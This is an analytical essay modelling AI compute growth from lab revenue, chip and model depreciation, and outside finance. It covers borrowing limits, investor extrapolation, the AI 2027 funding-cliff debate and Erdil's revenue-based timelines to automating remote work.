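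Calculating the revenue yield r from these figures requires the yearly rent on a dollar's worth of data centre. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI's bill of $14.5 billion per gigawatt is 38 cents a year per dollar of up-front cost. A cloud company that charged only for 15% wear, running costs and a 10% return would need 27 cents. At a compromise rent of about 33 cents, Anthropic's r was about 0.23 at the end of 2025, 0.69 in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.57 in the third. OpenAI's was about 0.3 in 2025.

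The estimate of r for the two companies combined is rougher, because OpenAI has not published its 2026 compute costs. The companies' combined annualised revenue was $105 billion at the end of August. If OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year since 2025, the two were spending a little under $100 billion a year on compute. Revenue would then be about $1.10 per dollar of compute spending, and r would be a little under 0.4.

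### How long chips and models last

The largest buyers of AI chips spread the cost of their servers over five to six years in their accounts. Microsoft, Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave use six years, and Meta uses five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers to five years in 2025 because AI was changing quickly. Some investors think these periods are too long. Modellers can't settle the dispute by looking at old AI chips, because companies bought most of the current stock recently.

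If every server lasts T years and the fleet isn't growing, a fraction 1/T leaves service each year. With a life of five and a half years, that is 18%. A growing fleet retires a smaller fraction because its chips are younger. Under steady growth at rate g, the servers retiring today are the ones bought T years ago, when purchases were smaller by a factor of exp(−g·T). Dividing those retirements by the whole fleet gives

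d = g / (exp(g·T) − 1)

d is 0.16 at a growth rate of 0.05 but only 0.06 at 0.35. A fleet that had tripled every year for longer than its servers last would retire 0.3% a year. So d is low during a boom and rises when it ends. A model with a constant d will tend to overstate retirements during the boom and miss the rise in replacement costs a few years after growth slows.

Data centres also contain parts that outlast the chips. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If the equipment lasts five and a half years and the rest lasts twenty, d is about 0.155 for a fleet that isn't growing. If the equipment lasted only three years, d would be 0.28.

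Trained models lose value far faster than the chips they run on. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI companies' models by changing one line of text. The researchers reconstructed weekly sales for 358 model versions from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026, using archived copies of the marketplace's pages. A model's abilities don't change after release, so the researchers treat any fall in its share of revenue as obsolescence. They track the share from the fourth week, when it has settled after the launch.

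The typical frontier model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and the company's own newer models take between a tenth and a third. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss. The decline is fastest in programming, where the share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes seven months, and in translation the researchers find no decline.

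A falling share doesn't have to mean falling revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the dollar revenue of models still on sale after a year was only 8% lower. But OpenRouter has grown much faster than the AI companies. At OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth rates, a model's revenue would fall by 67% to 78% in its first year. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models, whereas a hospital that has spent months testing one will probably keep it for longer.

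Obsolete models affect the loop through r, because the company has to keep part of its compute on research just to keep its customers. They don't belong in d, because K is a stock of chips, and a chip can run a new model as easily as an old one. Adding the 96% to d as well would count the same loss twice.

### Does each model pay for itself?

People who look at the same accounts disagree about whether AI companies have a profitable business. On one view, each model earns back its cost, and the losses come from building a bigger successor before the current model's revenue has arrived. Suppose a company trains a model for $1 billion. The next year the model earns $2 billion and costs $0.8 billion to serve, so it makes $0.2 billion over its life. That year the company also spends $3 billion on the successor, so its accounts show a loss of $1.8 billion. If all these yearly figures triple the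 year after, the loss grows to $5.4 billion, although every model makes money. The company becomes profitable once it stops increasing its training budget.

The opposing view is that the company can never stop training. If a model loses nearly all its market share in a year, most of the spending on its successor is a cost of staying in business. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that only 14% to 24% of spending on new models adds to the stock of valuable models, while the rest replaces what rivals have made obsolete. It also calculates that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had enough revenue after serving costs to cover this loss of value, unless the cost of OpenAI's free users is left out. Both companies show a surplus under the much slower depreciation rates that national statisticians use for software, so the disagreement is largely about how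 quickly a model loses its value.

The same paper calculates how much revenue a model has to earn. If a company keeps 60% of revenue after serving costs and the market grows about as fast as the big developers' revenue, the model's annualised revenue a month after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost. A $500 million training run would therefore need $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion in annualised revenue. Anthropic could easily meet that, since its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A $10 billion run would need $26 billion to $31 billion, about a third of Anthropic's current annualised revenue. The revenue actually needed is higher, because the final training run is only a small part of research compute.

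Anthropic's 2026 results support the first view so far. In the second and third quarters together, revenue exceeded all compute spending, including research on future models, by about $13 billion. That is more than three times what Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025. Some of the revenue came from models trained in 2026, so the comparison overstates what the older models earned, but not by enough to reverse the result. In the second quarter, Anthropic made a profit after paying for its current models, its next ones and its staff. OpenAI didn't come close to that in 2025. But one good quarter at one company doesn't show that the next, more expensive generation of models will earn back its cost.

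The second view is right about a single company that stops training. The paper's demand model implies that a large developer that released nothing new would lose 87% of its market share in the first year (a continuous rate of 2.07 a year). If such a company had used half its compute for research and moved it all to serving, its revenue would return to the starting level after about four months, even if it could immediately sell twice as much. If the whole market tripled each year, this would take a little over eight months. The earlier result that growth is fastest without any training therefore holds only for a few months.

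Each company would lose its share more slowly if they all stopped releasing better models at once, for example because investors stopped funding all of them. Only freely downloadable models would keep improving. In the same demand model, each company's share then falls at a rate of 0.53 a year, or 41% in the first year. Much of the cost of replacing models therefore comes from competition between the labs. A model of a single company should treat most research as a running cost, but an industry that lost its outside finance could cut research and keep much of its revenue. The revenue rule would then leave more money for compute than 2025's accounts suggest, though the industry would also approach full automation more slowly.

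### Low, central and high values

The reinvestment share s can't be above 1 without outside finance. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, so 1 is a reasonable central value. The low value of 0.8 allows for cloud companies that return some of their profit to shareholders. Anthropic has already committed much of its spending for years to come. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

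The low value of r is OpenAI's figure for 2025, the central value is the rough figure for both companies in August 2026, and the high value is Anthropic's figure for its best quarter. The central value of c is Anthropic's figure with every cost included, the high value leaves out share-based pay, and the low value allows for OpenAI's much larger overheads. The fast-growth value of d assumes a young fleet. The central values together give g = 0.05, and each row of the table changes one parameter while keeping the others at their central values.

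| Parameter | Slow growth | Central | Fast growth | g, slow | g, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue yield, r | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Share left after running costs, c | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Reinvestment share, s | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Yearly wear, d | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| All four together | | | | −0.21 | 0.36 |

With the central values, compute grows by only about 5% a year, before accounting for any lead time. With all four parameters at their most favourable values, it grows by 43%, about the same as in the original made-up example, which now looks optimistic. For compute to triple every year with the other parameters at their central values, r would have to be 2.5, more than three times its value in Anthropic's best quarter. Actual compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year, which a constant revenue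 yield can't explain. Outside finance paid for much of that growth, and Anthropic's yield roughly tripled in two quarters. The date that a revenue rule gives for full automation will depend heavily on whether r keeps rising.

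## Adding outside money to the rule

Like the leading labs, the AI industry as a whole spends far more than it earns from AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion. If they had no running costs and reinvested all of it, that would cover 14% of the capital spending. If half went on running costs, the rest would cover 7%. Other companies sell AI too, but even if total AI revenue were twice that of the two labs, with half still going on running costs, about 86% of the money would have to come from outside finance.

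The pure revenue rule is therefore a bad description of 2026. A forecaster who wants to keep it has to add outside money and decide what makes that money grow or stop.

### Where the money came from

Most of the money came from the profits of other businesses. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta make their money largely from shopping, advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Their annual reports show combined capital spending of about $150 billion in 2023, some of it on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, and the companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, which would be growth of about 71% a year from 2024.

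For a long time the four could easily afford this. They had $209 billion of free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, in the year to September 2025, but only $62 billion a year later. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more. Only Microsoft had a surplus, of $18.6 billion, and it would have been smaller if suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity on time. Alphabet's shortfall had causes besides construction, including a $5.2 billion European fine.

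These companies' AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of their income. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion that quarter, but this includes ordinary storage and hosting, as well as payments from AI labs that were spending investors' money. Meta's AI mostly makes advertisements more effective, so the return appears as advertising revenue, which the definition of AI revenue excludes. Some of the money counted as outside finance under the rule is therefore a return on earlier AI.

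Analysts expect the cash shortfall to last for a few years. Bank of America expects eight large builders, including Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave, to generate $3.3 trillion from operations between 2026 and 2028 and to put $3.7 trillion into capital spending, $2.9 trillion of it for AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* (2026). The research firm Arete forecasts a larger gap at fewer companies. It expects the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate, according to Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026). That spending figure may be low, because Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 alone, which would bring them close to $1.8 trillion a year early.

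Matt Brill, a bond manager at Invesco, is more optimistic in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). He expects the large cloud companies' free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. (Invesco may own these companies' bonds.) His forecast depends on earnings growing 30% a year, so it already assumes that much of the spending pays off.

Borrowing fills much of the gap. Bank of America counted $568 billion of AI-related borrowing in dollars for the year by September 2026. That included $259 billion of bonds from companies with strong credit ratings and $40 billion of high-yield bonds, which riskier companies sell. Another $256 billion was private credit and similar loans, in which investment funds or other lenders deal directly with the borrower. Goldman Sachs had expected the large cloud companies to borrow $250 billion in 2026. They had borrowed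 $296 billion by early November, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026), and Goldman now expects another $440 billion in 2027.

Chip makers also help their customers borrow. In one $35 billion package, Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the guaranteed notes and wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed notes, though the unguaranteed notes would also be repaid later in a default. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees could reach $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of that is for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, OpenAI promised to fill the campus only with Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

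These sums are much larger than the money that has changed hands. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Ohio guarantee takes effect only after the project has financing, land and power, and it grows as each building is finished, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. Nvidia also announced a $500 billion financing platform in August, but it had closed no loans by mid-November, according to *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In a model, a guarantee makes lenders willing to lend more against the same assets, but it doesn't buy chips directly.

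The last source is share sales and other private investment. Wang and Chen cite a figure of $285.9 billion for private investment in US AI companies in 2025.

Adding all these sources together would count some money twice. When an investor puts a dollar into Anthropic, Anthropic may pay it to Amazon for computing, and Amazon then reports it as cash from operations and spends it on chips. For the whole industry, it is safer to subtract reinvested AI revenue from total spending on AI infrastructure. The remainder is outside money, regardless of how many companies it passed through.

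### A term for outside money

Let f be the outside money that arrives each year per dollar of compute in place. The growth equation becomes

g = s·c·r + f − d

In the original worked example, reinvested revenue supplies 0.60 a year and wear takes away 0.25. For compute to triple every year, g has to be 1.10, so

f = 1.10 − 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.75

Gross investment, which includes replacing worn-out chips, is 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35. Outside finance supplies 0.75 of this, or 56%. If the outside money stopped, growth would fall from threefold to 1.42-fold a year.

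With the central values from company accounts, the industry depends more on outside money. Reinvested revenue is only 0.20 and wear is 0.15, so f has to be 1.05, or 84% of gross investment, to sustain threefold annual growth. Without outside money, growth would fall to 5% a year.

Adding f to the equation lets a modeller match any past growth rate. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the value of f that fits 2026 can't be used to predict 2030 unless the modeller explains what investors respond to. Three simple assumptions about this give quite different results.

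### A fixed amount each year

Suppose a parent company gives its AI business a fixed $75 billion a year. The business starts with $100 billion of compute and otherwise matches the worked example. At first f is 0.75, and compute grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. Because the gift is fixed, f shrinks as the business grows. After five years the business has $1.6 trillion of compute, f is below 0.05, and growth has slowed to about 49% a year. Growth eventually returns to the 42% a year that revenue alone can support, but the business stays a little over three years ahead of where it would have been without the gifts.

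A fixed amount of outside money matters more when revenue can't cover the cost of replacing compute. With a revenue yield of 0.3, the same business would shrink by about 7% a year on its own. If its parent added $75 billion a year, its compute would settle at about $1.1 trillion and stay there as long as the payments continued.

Profits from search, shopping and office software behave somewhat like this. They grow, but they don't triple just because AI spending triples. Bank of America forecasts that the eight builders will together generate an average of $1.1 trillion in operating cash a year. If AI capital spending tripled from $765 billion, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2027, about twice that amount. Profits from other businesses paid for the first years of the boom, but they can't pay for many more years of growth at the leading labs' pace.

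### A borrowing limit tied to assets

Lenders usually want something they can seize. Suppose they will lend up to a share λ of the value of a company's compute, at a yearly interest rate i, and the company always borrows to the limit. Its debt is λ·K, so each extra dollar of compute lets it borrow another λ dollars. If it reinvests everything left after interest,

K' = (c·r − i·λ − d)·K + λ·K'

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by K gives

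g = (c·r − i·λ − d) / (1 − λ)

In the worked example, if the company borrows half the value of its chips (λ = 0.5) at 10% interest, g rises from 0.35 to 0.60, so compute grows by 82% a year instead of 42%. To triple its compute every year, the company would have to borrow three quarters of the value of its chips.

Borrowing speeds up growth only if c·r − d, the yearly return on compute after wear, is higher than the interest rate. In the worked example the return is 35%, so almost any loan is worth taking. With the central values from company accounts it is only 5%. Bank of America puts the large cloud companies' after-tax cost of debt at about 5%, so on those values borrowing neither speeds up nor slows their growth. With the same 5% return, a company that borrowed half the value of its compute would stop growing at 10% interest and shrink by about 6% a year at 16%. Companies that borrow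 at such rates must expect the revenue yield to rise, so a model that includes their borrowing assumes some foresight.

Lenders can also change the limit. If they cut it from 50% to 40% over one year, the company in the worked example has to use some of its revenue to pay down debt. Its growth that year drops from 82% to about 45%, even though customers pay as much per chip as before.

### Investors who extrapolate recent revenue

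The third possibility is that investors look at how much revenue has grown and assume it will continue. Suppose they supply m dollars for every dollar by which yearly revenue rose over the past twelve months. In steady growth, revenue a year ago was exp(−g) times what it is today, so

g = s·c·r + m·r·(1 − exp(−g)) − d

In the worked example, compute triples every year if m is about 1.12. For comparison, Brill reports that the large cloud companies' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. That is $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings. The match with 1.12 is a coincidence, since that number is made up, and the earnings come from all the companies' businesses, not just AI. But lending has at least grown along with earnings.

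With investors like these, the company spends $1.35 on compute for every dollar of revenue, where before it could spend only 60 cents. Spending still depends on revenue, because the amount investors add depends on what customers paid in the past two years. A research breakthrough therefore brings in no money until someone buys the result.

Adding outside money changes how strongly spending reacts to sales. The table shows what happens if the revenue yield falls from 1.0 to 0.8, with every kind of outside finance set so that compute initially triples each year.

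| Outside finance | Yearly growth of compute, r = 1.0 | Yearly growth of compute, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Fixed amount | 3-fold at first, slowing to 1.42-fold | 2.7-fold at first, slowing to 1.26-fold |
| Loans up to 75% of assets, at 10% interest | 3-fold | 1.86-fold |
| Investors who extrapolate | 3-fold | 1.95-fold |

Without outside money, the weaker yield lowers g by 0.12. With extrapolating investors it lowers g by 0.43, more than three times as much, because the company has less to reinvest and investors put in less when they see slower growth. The table shows the rate at which growth settles. In the first year after the yield falls, growth drops further, to about 74% a year, because investors compare weak new sales with strong old ones. It then recovers to 95%. Extrapolating investors amplify good news in a similar way. If the yield rises from 1.0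 to 1.2, growth settles at about 4.6-fold a year. Borrowing against assets also amplifies a bad year, slightly more in this example, because the company owes interest however much customers pay.

Economists have found this kind of behaviour in other markets. Wang and Chen review models in which investors expect recent returns to continue, and markets become fragile when those beliefs reverse. Most of that work looks at returns on shares rather than at revenue. They also cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average returns. They think AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as speculative data-centre projects and AI applications with thin profits.

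None of these three kinds of outside finance makes growth accelerate indefinitely, because the compute added each year still rises at most in proportion to existing compute. A single injection could matter more in the capital equation that Jafari and colleagues use, if returns rise more than in proportion to capital. In a made-up example, capital K, in billions of dollars, changes by 0.05·K^1.5 − 0.25·K a year, so it shrinks below $25 billion and grows at an increasing rate above that. A company with $20 billion that raised $10 billion once would pass this threshold and keep growing without further outside investment.

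### What lenders did in 2026

The cloud company CoreWeave went from easy borrowing to distress within six months. In April it enlarged a bond sale because so many investors wanted to buy, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). In June it sold bonds that yielded 9.675%, and in August it raised its spending plans by $4 billion. By mid-October investors would buy the June bonds only at a much lower price, which pushed the yield to about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

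Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt and planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion on equipment in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of almost $13 billion. The price of insurance against a default implied a 63% chance of one within five years, up from 30% a year earlier. Such prices usually overstate the risk because sellers charge extra for bearing it. If CoreWeave had to refinance all its debt at 16%, it would pay about $8 billion a year in interest, more than 60% of its expected revenue.

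Other weak borrowers had trouble too. Lenders to an Anthropic-backed project in Norway asked for high interest and a provision tied to its credit rating, according to *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026). *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reports that a Korean cloud company's share sale went badly, although analysts thought that CoreWeave and similar firms could still raise money in other ways. Wallstreetcn's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, describes three large banks as more cautious about data-centre loans. All four high-yield bond sales for data centres since July were at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. One of the four was for a site that Meta will rent, so even a strong tenant was no longer enough to reassure buyers.

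But developers accepted the higher costs and withdrew no major deal. The large cloud companies and other big borrowers raised another $67 billion between late October and early November, shortly after CoreWeave's worst week. Highly rated AI bonds yielded 1.48 percentage points more than US government bonds, compared with 0.77 points for bonds from other highly rated companies.

Simple extrapolation from revenue doesn't explain this well. CoreWeave still had a long list of signed orders. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day, their largest fall ever, just after it reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Disappointing advertising sales were part of the reason, but investors had also begun to look at the cash left after capital spending. Brill adds that lenders now prefer finished buildings to construction sites and want faster repayment and more collateral. The version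 with a borrowing limit fits lenders' behaviour better, provided the limit can tighten when spending far exceeds cash. The limit should also differ between borrowers, since a single λ for the whole industry wouldn't reflect the difference between Amazon and CoreWeave.

A tighter limit doesn't always reduce construction. When the interest premium on AI debt jumped in July 2026, some companies postponed bond sales. Bank of America thinks companies will sell shares or convertible bonds, or cut their spending, if debt becomes too expensive. It also suspects that power supplies, permits and building time may hold back construction more than money does.

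### The funding cliff

Some forecasters fear that outside money could disappear almost at once. This argument became prominent after *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027. The forum post *Comments on “AI 2027”* objects that the exact year matters a great deal because spending can't keep growing as it has. According to the post, such AI may well arrive if current growth is enough to produce it by 2027, but if it takes until 2028, the money could run out first, and general AI might not come until the mid-2030s or later.

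OpenAI spent $4 billion on research and development in 2024. At the post's growth rate of 2.6 times a year, this would reach $70 billion in 2027 and $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion of venture capital invested in business software worldwide in 2024. Google is richer, but by the post's estimate it would need at least $1.2 trillion of new revenue to pay for research on the 2028 scale. According to the post, investors ultimately want profits, so a company that is close to general AI but still losing money won't be able to raise such sums, and research spending would then fall tenfold or more.

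A rough calculation shows how bad the fall would have to be. If compute spending and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year and chips improve by 45% a year, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The table assumes that investors withdraw when AI is one year of that growth short of the goal, and shows how long the last 13-fold increase takes without their money.

| After investors withdraw | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time to finish the last step |
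|---|---|---|
| Compute in dollars grows by 42% a year | 6.2-fold | 1.4 years |
| Compute in dollars grows by 5% a year | 4.6-fold | 1.7 years |
| The same, and algorithms improve at half the rate | 2.6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Nobody buys chips, 15% wear out each year, chips stop improving, and algorithms improve at half the rate | 1.5-fold | 6.4 years |

Full automation is delayed from 2028 to the mid-2030s only in the last row. The post predicts something like that case, because chip makers with no customers would stop developing better chips. In the milder cases, chips and algorithms keep improving, so the delay is only months or a year or two. The delay depends especially on algorithmic research, which also needs money and compute.

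An *AI 2027* author replied to the post, doubting that the cliff would be so steep and arguing that if general AI is close in 2027, revenue will be higher by then and investment will continue, though perhaps more slowly. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies lose money mainly because they spend so much on research. If they all had to cut back together, none would fall behind a rival that kept spending, and they could live on revenue from their existing customers. Compute would also get cheaper, because data centre owners would rather rent out their chips at 20–30% of the price that would repay the construction cost than leave them idle. Each research dollar could then buy three to five times as much compute. The post's author replied that cheaper compute wouldn't help companies that own their chips or are locked into fixed-price contracts, and that OpenAI probably wouldn't change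 course in time.

Revenue since then supports the reply. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $140 billion in 2027, which the post called implausible. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from less than $9 billion in November 2025 to about $81 billion in October 2026. But partial success doesn't remove the need for investors. With everything else at its central value, the rise in Anthropic's revenue yield in the first half of 2026 lowers the f needed for yearly tripling only from about 1.14 to 0.90. If investors withdrew, revenue on that scale would make the drop less steep, but it couldn't keep compute growing at the same pace.

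*Finance and AI Timelines*, another forum post from spring 2025, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a sudden stop. It predicted that a recession or a fall in share prices would force AI companies to earn profits within 12 to 18 months. The companies would move staff and compute from automating AI research to products such as customer-service agents and search. Progress would then continue at the pace of sales, as under the pure revenue rule. Eighteen months later, spending was still rising and the labs had plenty of investors, so the forecast was early and may have been wrong.

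A commenter on that post suggested that if venture capital dried up, frontier research would survive inside profitable technology companies or with state backing. The 2026 figures make this plausible. Bank of America forecasts that the eight large builders will generate an average of about $1.1 trillion a year from operations through 2028, more than the whole industry's AI capital spending in 2026. Even if every lender and new shareholder withdrew, the builders' managers could in principle keep spending at the 2026 level, though they would have little left for dividends or their other businesses. Spending would fall tenfold only if these managers also lost confidence in AI. However, the builders' cash flow includes what AI labs pay them for computing, and part of that would disappear if the labs lost their investors.

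## Projecting AI revenue and reading off a date

A forecaster can also get a date without estimating the parameters in the growth equation, by estimating how much AI would earn once it could do all the work in question and extending the trend in AI revenue until it reaches that level. The trend already includes the effects of reinvestment, outside finance and better models, so the method assumes that they will keep contributing in the same way. The forecaster also has to guess how quickly growth will slow, and this guess can move the date by decades.

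### Erdil's projection from Nvidia's sales

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses this method to estimate when AI will be able to do all remote work, a narrower goal than full automation. The revenue target comes from wages. US workers receive about 60% of GDP, and Dingel and Neiman (2020) found that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Multiplying the two gives about 28% of US GDP, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the world figure would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers it to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

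Which trend to extend is less obvious. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over, and the share of US income that goes to workers has changed so slowly that extending that trend would put automation a century or more away. Erdil thinks revenue is the most reliable guide, and chooses Nvidia's because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

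Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion takes a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is 7.6 years, which agrees with the 7 to 8 years Erdil gets by extending Nvidia's exponential growth.

Erdil puts the chance of automating all remote work within ten years at only about 30%, because growth this fast usually slows. Nvidia's annualised revenue had been growing by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter since early 2023. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. When revenue grows by a fixed dollar amount each quarter, its percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Erdil's preferred forecast lies between this and a constant percentage growth rate, with the rate falling by about 30% per doubling.

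### What a slowdown adds

If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, the second takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 years, the third takes 2.04 years and the seventh takes 8.5 years. The table shows the total time for seven doublings at several rates of slowdown.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
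| 20% | 15 |
| 25% | 19 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 |

Erdil's median forecast for automating remote work is about 20 years, which in this simple version corresponds to a slowdown of 25% per doubling. Erdil writes that the exact percentage doesn't matter because any slowdown would put automation decades away, but in the table a 10% slowdown adds less than three years. A forecaster would also find it hard to tell 10% from 30% after only two or three doublings.

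The seventh doubling is also the least believable. It takes revenue from $10 trillion to $20 trillion at only 8.5% a year. By then AI would be earning half as much as all the world's remote workers do now, and Erdil expects growth to accelerate once AI has automated much of the economy, because people will reinvest the extra output in chips, factories and research. (Erdil doubts that better software alone could cause an acceleration before that.)

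Erdil also arrives at 20 years from a separate estimate of computing needs. AI's advantage over people seems to shrink as tasks get harder. By Erdil's rough figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that AI agents do. So the first AI that can do all remote work may need about as much computing as the brains it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 calculations per second, roughly ten times Erdil's estimate for all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to about four million brains. Erdil admits that AI could be more or less efficient than a brain, so the agreement between the two estimates only weakly supports either.

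The dotcom boom is the best historical argument for a slowdown. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, rising from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed about tenfold. Erdil counts at most two more doublings, after inflation, in the 25 years since.

This history is a good reason to expect AI growth to slow eventually, but it doesn't fit a steady slowdown of 30% per doubling, since revenue doubled about ten times before growth collapsed. Suppose AI revenue starts at $100 billion and doubles every year, then slows to doubling every ten years. If the slowdown comes at $800 billion, revenue takes 49 years in total to reach $20 trillion. If it comes at $6.4 trillion, revenue takes 22 years. In both cases, extrapolating from revenue before the slowdown would give seven years.

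### Revenue since 2025

AI revenue has grown much faster since Erdil wrote. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The Journal partly attributes the stall to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $131 billion at the end of October.

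The table extends each period's growth rate to $20 trillion, with and without Erdil's slowdown.

| Period | Combined annualised revenue | Growth per year | Years from then to $20 trillion | Years with a 30% slowdown per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 7.1 | 89 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 4.2 | 29 |
| January–August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold | 2.6 | 11 |
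| August–October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4-fold | 5.7 | 23 |

A forecaster using this method in August would have predicted the automation of remote work in 2029, or around 2038 with the slowdown. By the end of October, three more months of data had moved the first date by three years, to 2032, and the second by about 12 years, to around 2050.

Even the last growth rate is uncertain. The table counts three months from August's total because the Anthropic part dates from the end of July. If the whole $105 billion dated from the end of August, growth since then would be 3.8-fold a year and $20 trillion would be 3.8 years away. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure. A company can calculate it from revenue over a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which period it uses.

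Accounting methods can cause larger errors. In September, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure was meant to help investors compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts the full price of sales through cloud partners. OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion. Adding the $70 billion to the series would have produced a combined total of $151 billion in October, growth of 4.3-fold a year since August, and a date only 3.4 years away. A forecaster who uses either method throughout will get about the same growth rate, provided that partner sales are a steady share of OpenAI's total.

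Anthropic's prospectus also gives the revenue it earned in each quarter, without annualizing it, and these figures show growth slowing too. Nolan reports that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. If sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by 4.7. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, so some of the slowdown came from lower prices rather than weaker demand.

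So far, growth has not slowed as steadily as Erdil's forecast assumes. Combined revenue has doubled more than four times since the start of 2025. If growth had started at its 2025 pace and fallen by 30% with each doubling, it would now be about 45% a year. Growth was still about 140% a year in the weak months after August.

Epoch AI suggests that revenue grows in bursts when models become good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI earned a reported $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The 2026 burst seems to have begun around the end of 2025, when coding agents became reliable enough to use widely. This is the stack of S-curves described earlier, so the growth rate can rise as well as fall, and the date depends largely on how many bursts are left.

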